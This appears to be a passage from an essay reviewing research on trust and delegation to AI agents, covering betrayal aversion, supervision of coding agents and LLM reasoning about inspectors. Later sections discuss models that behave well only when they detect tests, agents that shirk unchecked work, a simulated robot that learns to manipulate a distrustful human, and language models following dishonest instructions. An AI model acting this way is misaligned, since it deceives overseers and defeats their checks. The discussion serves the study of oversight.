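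In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, people who earned money for good performance strongly preferred human help, even after seeing the AI do better. Presenting the same task in terms of losses reduced the aversion to the AI. Hüholt and Szech also tested a version with losses, in which participants decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy. It made no significant difference, perhaps because participants had none of their own money at stake.

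Surveys described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* support a simpler account for everyday decisions. People mostly chose whichever decision-maker cost less, made fewer mistakes and worked faster, although they wanted a person involved when more was at stake. However, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of language models as advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations, concludes that people's perceptions and reluctance to adopt an agent can limit what they gain from it, even when the agent negotiates better than a human could.

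### Why people want better odds from a person

A may also prefer a machine because a person can betray A's trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other bet with the same odds. In their game, A can choose a safe $10 for each player. If A trusts B instead, B can either give them both $15 or take $22 and leave A with $8. If A cares only about average earnings, A should trust B when the chance of getting $15 is above two in seven, or about 29%.

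The researchers asked A how high the chance of meeting a trustworthy B would have to be for A to trust B, rather than asking whether A would trust B. They called this A's minimum acceptable probability and compared it with the actual share of Bs who had chosen to split the money. If that share was at least as high as A's minimum, A had to trust and got the payoff that A's assigned B had chosen. Otherwise A got the safe $10.

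Under these rules A does best by answering honestly. Suppose A would accept a chance as low as 40% but says 60%. If half the Bs are trustworthy, A gets the $10 and misses a bet A would have preferred. If A says 20% instead and the true share is 30%, A has to take a bet A would rather avoid. How trustworthy A thinks people are shouldn't affect the answer, because A is stating a condition, not making a prediction. The method therefore separates A's threshold for trusting from A's first-order belief about B, whereas a simple choice to trust or not depends on both.

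Bohnet and Zeckhauser offered other people the same bet, but with marbles drawn from an urn deciding the outcome instead of B. In one version, the draw also determined the earnings of a second person, who made no decision.

| What decides the outcome | Who else is paid | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | The person who chooses | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| A draw from an urn | A person with no choice | 0.32 | 0.29 |
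| A draw from an urn | Nobody | 0.37 | 0.30 |

People wanted much better odds from a person than from an urn. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to betrayal aversion, which means that losing money through someone's betrayal feels worse than losing the same amount by bad luck. The table allows a rough estimate of the difference if we assume that A otherwise values every dollar equally. A minimum of 0.54 implies that getting $8 after a betrayal feels like getting about $4.10, while a minimum of 0.32 implies that getting $8 from an unlucky draw feels like getting about $7.60. The betrayal therefore feels like losing about another $3.50.

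A may want better odds from a person for other reasons, such as disliking the loss of control, finding it tiring to judge a stranger, or not wanting to owe a payoff to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who had let them down, which fits betrayal aversion better than these alternatives. This is indirect support at best, because the employers may have wanted to punish unfairness whether or not they felt betrayed. The basic finding has held up elsewhere. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally set higher minimum odds when a person decided the outcome.

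### A computer that hides the betrayal

A cleverer design keeps the human trustee and changes only what the truster finds out. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) used a game in which both players got $5 if the truster didn't trust. Otherwise the trustee either split $30 evenly or took $28 and left the truster $2. In one version, a computer paid trusters according to a random draw from all the trustees' decisions in that session. This left the odds unchanged, but a truster who got $2 could not tell whether their own partner had betrayed them.

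In the ordinary game, 65% of trusters trusted their partner, compared with 92% when the computer was in between. In a third version, trusters could choose how they would be paid, and all of them took the risk under one payment method or the other. Each group had only 25 to 30 trusters, but the gap between the first two is large. *What you don't know won't hurt you* (Aimone and Houser, 2012), the fuller account of these experiments, reports that the possibility of learning about a betrayal reduces investment by about a third. A dislike of giving up control can't explain the difference, because trusters depended on other people's choices in both the ordinary and the computer version.

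The trustees in these versions did not know that a computer might hide their decisions. When the researchers told everyone this, the share of trustees who took the $28 rose from 66% to 85%. The average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the safe $5, and only 59% of trusters trusted. The researchers also put trusters and trustees in the same room for this version, which may also have affected the results.

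The trustees seem to have held back from betrayal partly because they expected a betrayed partner to feel bad, which is a second-order belief. Hiding the betrayal spared trusters the bad feeling but also removed one of the trustees' reasons to be honest. The truster's dislike of betrayal therefore helps discourage it, provided trustees know about that dislike.

### Which experiments can tell the explanations apart

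A might choose a machine over a person because A thinks the machine has no intentions to worry about, because A thinks it is more competent, or because A would mind less if it failed. We can't tell which from the choice alone. Suppose, using Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, that A thinks a person and a machine would each deliver the $15 50% of the time. If A requires at least a 54% chance from the person but only 32% from the machine, A accepts only the machine. A might instead require 40% from both, but expect the person to deliver 35% of the time and the machine 60%. A would again accept only the machine, but this time only because A thinks it is more competent.

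An experimenter could tell these two people apart by asking each for two minimum acceptable probabilities, one for the human delegate and one for the machine. Greater competence should raise A's estimate of the machine but leave A's minimum unchanged. If A's minimum is lower for the machine than for the human, A must have some other reason to prefer the machine.

Another method is to make the machine behave exactly like a person. In 2020, Eric Schniter and colleagues ran trust games in which robots repeated the choices that people had made in the same situation. Participants invested about as much in the robots as in other people, although their social emotions about the outcome differed. If they believed that the robots would behave as people had, this result counts against both of the other explanations, since neither the lack of intentions nor the weaker feelings made them invest more.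 Hüholt and Szech's AI also imitated people, but their participants didn't know that and could have thought it was wiser.

Betrayal aversion also probably doesn't explain Hüholt and Szech's results. Their participants had no money of their own at stake, the delegate gained nothing by choosing badly, and anyone who delegated never learned which charity got the donation. Researchers could repeat Aimone and Houser's experiment with both kinds of delegate to test whether, when betrayal is possible, being let down by a machine hurts less than being let down by a person. If hiding the outcome made people more willing to trust a person but not a machine, they would seem to mind betrayal only by the person.

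It is harder to test whether people reason less about a machine's intentions, because willingness to delegate doesn't measure reasoning. Brain scans suggest that people think less about partners they believe to be computers, but these scans are hard to interpret. Barak and Costa-Gomes used a more direct method and asked the students to explain themselves. Researchers could go further and pay people for accurate guesses about what the delegate will do and what it expects of them. They could also offer free information about the delegate's aims and see who declines it.

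Some people refuse to delegate because they want to decide for themselves. To measure this, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ask each person how willing they are to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Someone who refuses both may want to keep control and have no particular opinion of machines. Hüholt and Szech's experiment gave each person only one possible delegate, so it can compare groups but cannot identify such people.

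### What other people make of a machine delegate

Having a machine act for A also affects how A treats other people and how they treat A. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money with someone else gave that person less. People who usually care about others were more likely to involve the AI, as were those who thought it bore more responsibility for the outcome. By assigning it responsibility, they were treating the AI as more than a tool. For comparison, the researchers gave another group an ordinary computer program that worked under the same rules.

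A machine may save A some higher-order reasoning when A wants to do something wrong. If A asks a person to cheat, A has to consider whether they will refuse and what they will then think of A. In experiments described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people wrote instructions for a delegate who would report a die roll or an income for them. There was some evidence that people intended more dishonesty when writing for a language model than for a person. The models were also far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The experiments did not measure whether people had thought about how the delegate would judge them, so concern about being judged is only one possible reason for the difference in intended dishonesty.

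In the trust game reported in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making*, a lender could decide on a loan personally or delegate the decision to a human agent or an algorithm. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger when an algorithm had made the decision. They said this was because the lender had made little effort and was hardly involved.

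Guilt aversion suggests another reason for a lender to decide in person. Doing so shows the borrower that the lender expects repayment, which gives a guilt-averse borrower more reason to repay. When an algorithm decides, the borrower learns nothing about what the lender expects. Even a borrower the algorithm judged correctly may then fail to repay, because they don't feel that anyone is counting on the money. The lenders in the experiment were nevertheless more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

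## Relying on AI agents without checking them

A lender who lets an algorithm decide on a loan delegates one choice, but someone who asks an AI agent to write a program delegates many small ones and has to decide how many to check. In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo holds that this decision reveals trust. On her account, A trusts B with a task if A picks B for being trustworthy, leaves the task to B and doesn't supervise.

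Taddeo worked out her definition for programs that deal with one another, such as automated buyers and sellers. A buyer calculates a seller's success rate on similar tasks and trusts the seller if the rate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the buyer trusts a seller that has delivered 194 of 200 orders but not one that has delivered 186. The record covers only one kind of task, since a program that is good at collecting data about purchases may be bad at keeping that data private. Two programs without records can still do business, but Taddeo doesn't call this trust, and compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday when they first meet.

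Of the three activities that trust might stop, her definition most clearly removes checking. In Taddeo's *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk over to look, and he doesn't ask her how she knows. The first omission is a check he skips, and the second is closer to not questioning. Neither has anything to do with what Alice believes about Bob. Trust between programs can't remove modelling either, because Taddeo assumes that they have no mental states, and the buyer only counts successes. (She calls trust a "second-order property", but she means that it changes how another relation, such as buying, takes place. The phrase has nothing to do with second-order beliefs.)

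She also describes two bank customers. One reads reviews, meets the staff and sees that the bank has paid her bills on time before she stops thinking about them. The other picks a bank at random because he would rather not think about bills at all. Both delegate without supervising, but only the first has considered whether the bank deserves her trust.

Taddeo proposes measuring trust by the effort it saves. If *x* is the share of its resources that an agent uses on a task it has delegated, its trust is (1 − 2*x*)³. An agent that uses none scores 1, one that uses a quarter scores 0.125, and one that uses them all scores −1, which is complete distrust. Supervising an AI agent can be very tiring, and like other measures based on checking, this one doesn't distinguish people who check less because they are tired from people who check less because they trust the agent.

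### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervise the agent.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
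| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one than new users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic, this is because new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the two rates don't establish it. How often people interrupt depends on how much they watch and how often they dislike what they see. Someone who watches every turn and stops 9% of them has the same rate as someone who watches 30% of turns and stops 30% of those. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. The users who approve everything automatically may also be different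 people from those who interrupt. The 40% figure comes from users' 750th session, and people who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the tool before then.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, which Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, although the news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

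Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions doesn't by itself show that staff had come to trust the agent, because a supervisor who kept recalculating whether to rely on it would also intervene less as it improved.

People may also supervise less because a task has too many steps. Anthropic estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex ones. If each step takes ten seconds to read, reading every step takes a minute for a six-step task and an hour and forty minutes for a 600-step task.

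People who approve every action an agent takes may not be supervising it carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives this fatigue plenty of time to develop. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading appears to be supervising but checks nothing, so turning on automatic approval doesn't change how much they check.

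Anthropic sells the product it is studying, so independent evidence would be valuable, but there is little so far. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, most participants found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had gone down. The study offers two hypotheses for later research. The first, which would fit Anthropic's explanation, is that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it review its approval requests less closely. The second is that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, in which case fatigue rather than trust would explain some of the missing checks.

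The study's advice applies whichever explanation is right. Agents could confirm the goal before they start, carry out low-risk actions freely, ask about risky ones and never take certain others. Developers should also be able to undo what an agent has done. Like the body armour in Schelling's example of the homeowner and the burglar, these measures limit the harm a mistake can do and so reduce the need for trust.

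Watching an agent at work can't reveal every kind of mistake. Taddeo warns against "trust and forget", in which people remember a technology only once it has gone badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. A judge who looked carefully at one score at a time could easily have missed this difference, because it appears only across many cases.

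### A delegate that anticipates inspection

A user who checks one in four of an agent's actions learns about the rest only if the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being checked. The inspection game models an agent that might behave differently. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee is better off working only if the employer inspects.

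*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models as the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tried to anticipate what the employee expected. People earned an average of 0.545 points a round, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not significantly less. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model shirked at least 95% of the time and earned less than 0.38. When GPT-4.1 had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 0.556.

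Sohail and colleagues then compared several explanations of how each player chose. The best explanation for both people and GPT-5 was that the employee considers how its own choices affect what the employer expects. Such an employee might work for a few rounds so that the employer stops inspecting. Anyone who relies on occasional checks should worry about this use of second-order beliefs.

But a good fit doesn't show that a player has understood its opponent. The same explanation fitted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash best when the model had to make predictions first, yet those predictions were wrong more often than chance. The explanation also underestimates how often GPT-5 changed its choice, implying a switch in 43% of rounds when the actual figure was 53%.

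In rock-paper-scissors against opponents programmed to reason at levels 0, 1 and 2, GPT-5 did better than people at every level. People's scores fell as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people, who had three seconds per choice and faced all three opponents in a row, whereas each copy of GPT-5 faced only one. But newer models have come out since the researchers collected these data in 2025, so GPT-5's results probably understate what current models can do.

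### Ten levels deep, but bad at reading the opponent

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tests how far higher-order reasoning can go. In one of its four games, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly one less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. A level-1 player asks for 68 and gets 92 against a level-0 player, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Because each level has a different answer, a player's choice shows how deeply they reasoned, unlike in many older games.

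When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, three of the four models gave exactly the right answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was exactly right in only about half of trials but within one level in more than 90%. It worked out each step correctly but tended to stop one step early. Wilson and colleagues' readers did little better than guessing on their new level-five questions, although following who thinks what in a story is a different task from applying one rule ten times.

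The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. They were right in 80% to 91% of trials in the game above, but in less than 3% of trials in a bargaining game. When the opponent wasn't reasoning at all, the models often recognised this but still reasoned several steps too far. Alon and colleagues' wary receiver made a related mistake with simple senders. A model that can reason ten levels deep can therefore still misjudge the person it is working for.

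Models may also appear to reason about others when they are only following a trend. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, designed a game to separate the two. Fifty copies of a model each decide whether to join a project at an announced price. Each has a private benefit from joining, between 0 and 49, and gains a further 0.25 for every participant. At a price of 30, everyone with a private benefit above 23.3 joins in equilibrium. A player at that threshold expects about 26.7 participants, who add about 6.7 to its benefit and make joining worth 30, the same as the price. Earlier prices don't affect this calculation.

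When prices rose steadily, showing GPT-5 three earlier rounds reduced the typical gap between the actual number of participants and the equilibrium from 6.2 to 0.8. When prices jumped up and down in a pattern the researchers call converging, the gap was still 6.5 after up to six earlier rounds, about the same as with single prices and no history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly extending a trend.

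The evidence is less clear than this suggests. In another sequence, which the researchers call diverging, three rounds of history reduced the gap from 17.2 to 3.3. Using history can also be sensible, because the equilibrium is the best choice only if everyone else plays it, and the other 49 copies weren't playing it. A player who saw this should have learned from the copies' past choices, as people do when they play the beauty contest several times.

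Someone relying on an agent may not care much whether it is reasoning about the inspector or only following patterns. If inspections always come on Mondays, an agent can learn to shirk on Tuesdays without forming any belief about the inspector's beliefs. Irregular checks should work better against an agent that only follows patterns, since they give it no pattern to follow. An agent that reasons about the inspector might notice other clues, such as which tasks the inspector cares about.

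### When a good record stops being evidence

Taddeo's buyer trusts a seller because of the seller's record. Much of an AI system's early record comes from tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes a good record weaker grounds for trust, because the model may behave differently when it detects no test.

Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is unreliable in this way. A reliable model passes every test, while an unreliable one passes every test it recognises as a test and fails half of those it mistakes for real work. The model then passes 20 tests in a row.

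| Share of tests an unreliable model would recognise | Chance that the model is unreliable after 20 passes |
|---|---|
| None | almost zero |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4.5% |
| All | 5% |

If an unreliable model would recognise every test, A learns nothing from the results. If it would recognise 99% of the tests, A needs about 200 passes to become as confident as A would be after 20 passes if it recognised only 90%.

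Without plotting anything, the model could learn in training to take extra care with certain kinds of tasks, and then be less careful with tasks that look different. It could also mistake real work for a test, and might then do harm by acting as if nothing real were at stake.

Evaluation awareness brings back the need to reason about an agent's beliefs, which a simple record seemed to make unnecessary. Taddeo's buyer needs only a first-order belief about what the seller will do. Once A suspects that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, A also needs second-order beliefs about what the model believed during the tests and what it will believe afterwards. A can avoid some of this reasoning by checking real work at random, as in Han and colleagues' model, provided the agent can't tell which tasks A will check. Random checks are a poor way to test an agent on anything dangerous,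 because a failure would do real damage.

An agent may also consider how much someone trusts it. In Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), *ToP-ToM*, a robot advises a simulated human in a card game in which players can accuse an opponent of cheating. The human's trust depends on how often the robot's advice has been right or wrong. The human tends to follow the advice when it fully trusts the robot and to do the opposite when it trusts the robot very little.

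For example, suppose the human's trust is only 0.2 and the cards favor neither choice. Under the researchers' formulas, the human calls out the opponent 43% of the time when the robot recommends it and 57% of the time when the robot advises against it. The robot can therefore make a call more likely by advising against it. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the robot only for the team's results, it learned to do this. A human who found out would have good reason to trust the robot even less, so the researchers also made the human's trust part of its reward. The results come from simulated people who react to distrust in a fixed way, and real people might ignore a robot they don't trust.

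### Should machines model each other before trusting each other?

Taddeo's programs trust each other without representing what the other believes. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, argue that language models running a mobile phone network need to model each other before trusting each other. After an outage, so many phones may try to reconnect at once that they block the channels that set up connections. Data traffic then falls, and an agent that looks only at traffic may report that the network is idle. If another agent believes the report and switches off some capacity, the outage gets worse. Checking the first agent's data would not reveal the mistake, because the data are accurate.

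Chergui and colleagues propose that the receiver work out what an agent with the sender's data ought to have concluded, then divide the sender's stated confidence by the distance between that conclusion and the actual report. The receiver gives more weight to reports with a higher ratio. To do this, it needs a second-order belief, and it makes a new assessment for each message. Trust in their proposal therefore results from higher-order reasoning and doesn't end it.

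They tested the idea in a simulation with five small language models. Four of the models, including the receiver, had never learned to recognise this kind of overload and wrongly reported that the network was idle, while the fifth reported its state correctly.

| Levels of modelling | Correct decisions | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.32 ms |
| 1 | 5% | 0.40 ms |
| 2 | 100% | 1.52 ms |
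| 3 | 8% | 2.57 ms |

Chergui and colleagues conclude that machines should model each other to exactly two levels. They argue that the receiver can compare a second-level estimate with measurements of the network, but no measurement shows what another agent thinks the receiver believes.

One simulated emergency is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the researchers designed it so that the majority was wrong. They also describe the second and third levels in almost the same terms. Both involve what the other agent believes about the receiver, so it is hard to say where the limit of two levels falls. A receiver that ignored its third-level estimate would do as well as one that stopped at two levels. The drop to 8% therefore depends on how the simulation uses that estimate, and doesn't show that deeper reasoning must fail.

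The reported figures also suggest that the right agent won mainly because it was confident. Its report was 6.7 units from what the receiver expected, while the reports of two of the three mistaken neighbours were only 2.7 and 2.6 units away. But its confidence was 40 and theirs was about 3, so its ratio of confidence to distance was 6.0 and theirs was about 1.2. If one of those two had been equally confident at the same distance, its ratio would have been about 15 and the receiver would have believed it. Chergui and colleagues want to discourage false confidence by scoring each agent over time on whether its confidence was justified. That would make trust depend on a track record again, as in Taddeo's account.

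Modelling is also of limited use when agents want different things. Chergui and colleagues use a result from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about a sender who would gain by exaggerating. The receiver expects exaggeration, so it can believe only rough statements such as "high" or "low". On the paper's scale, the sender has three believable messages when the agents' goals differ by 0.05. When they differ by 0.25, it has only one, and the receiver learns nothing from it. Two agents working for rival companies could then model each other perfectly and still have no reason to believe each other's reports.
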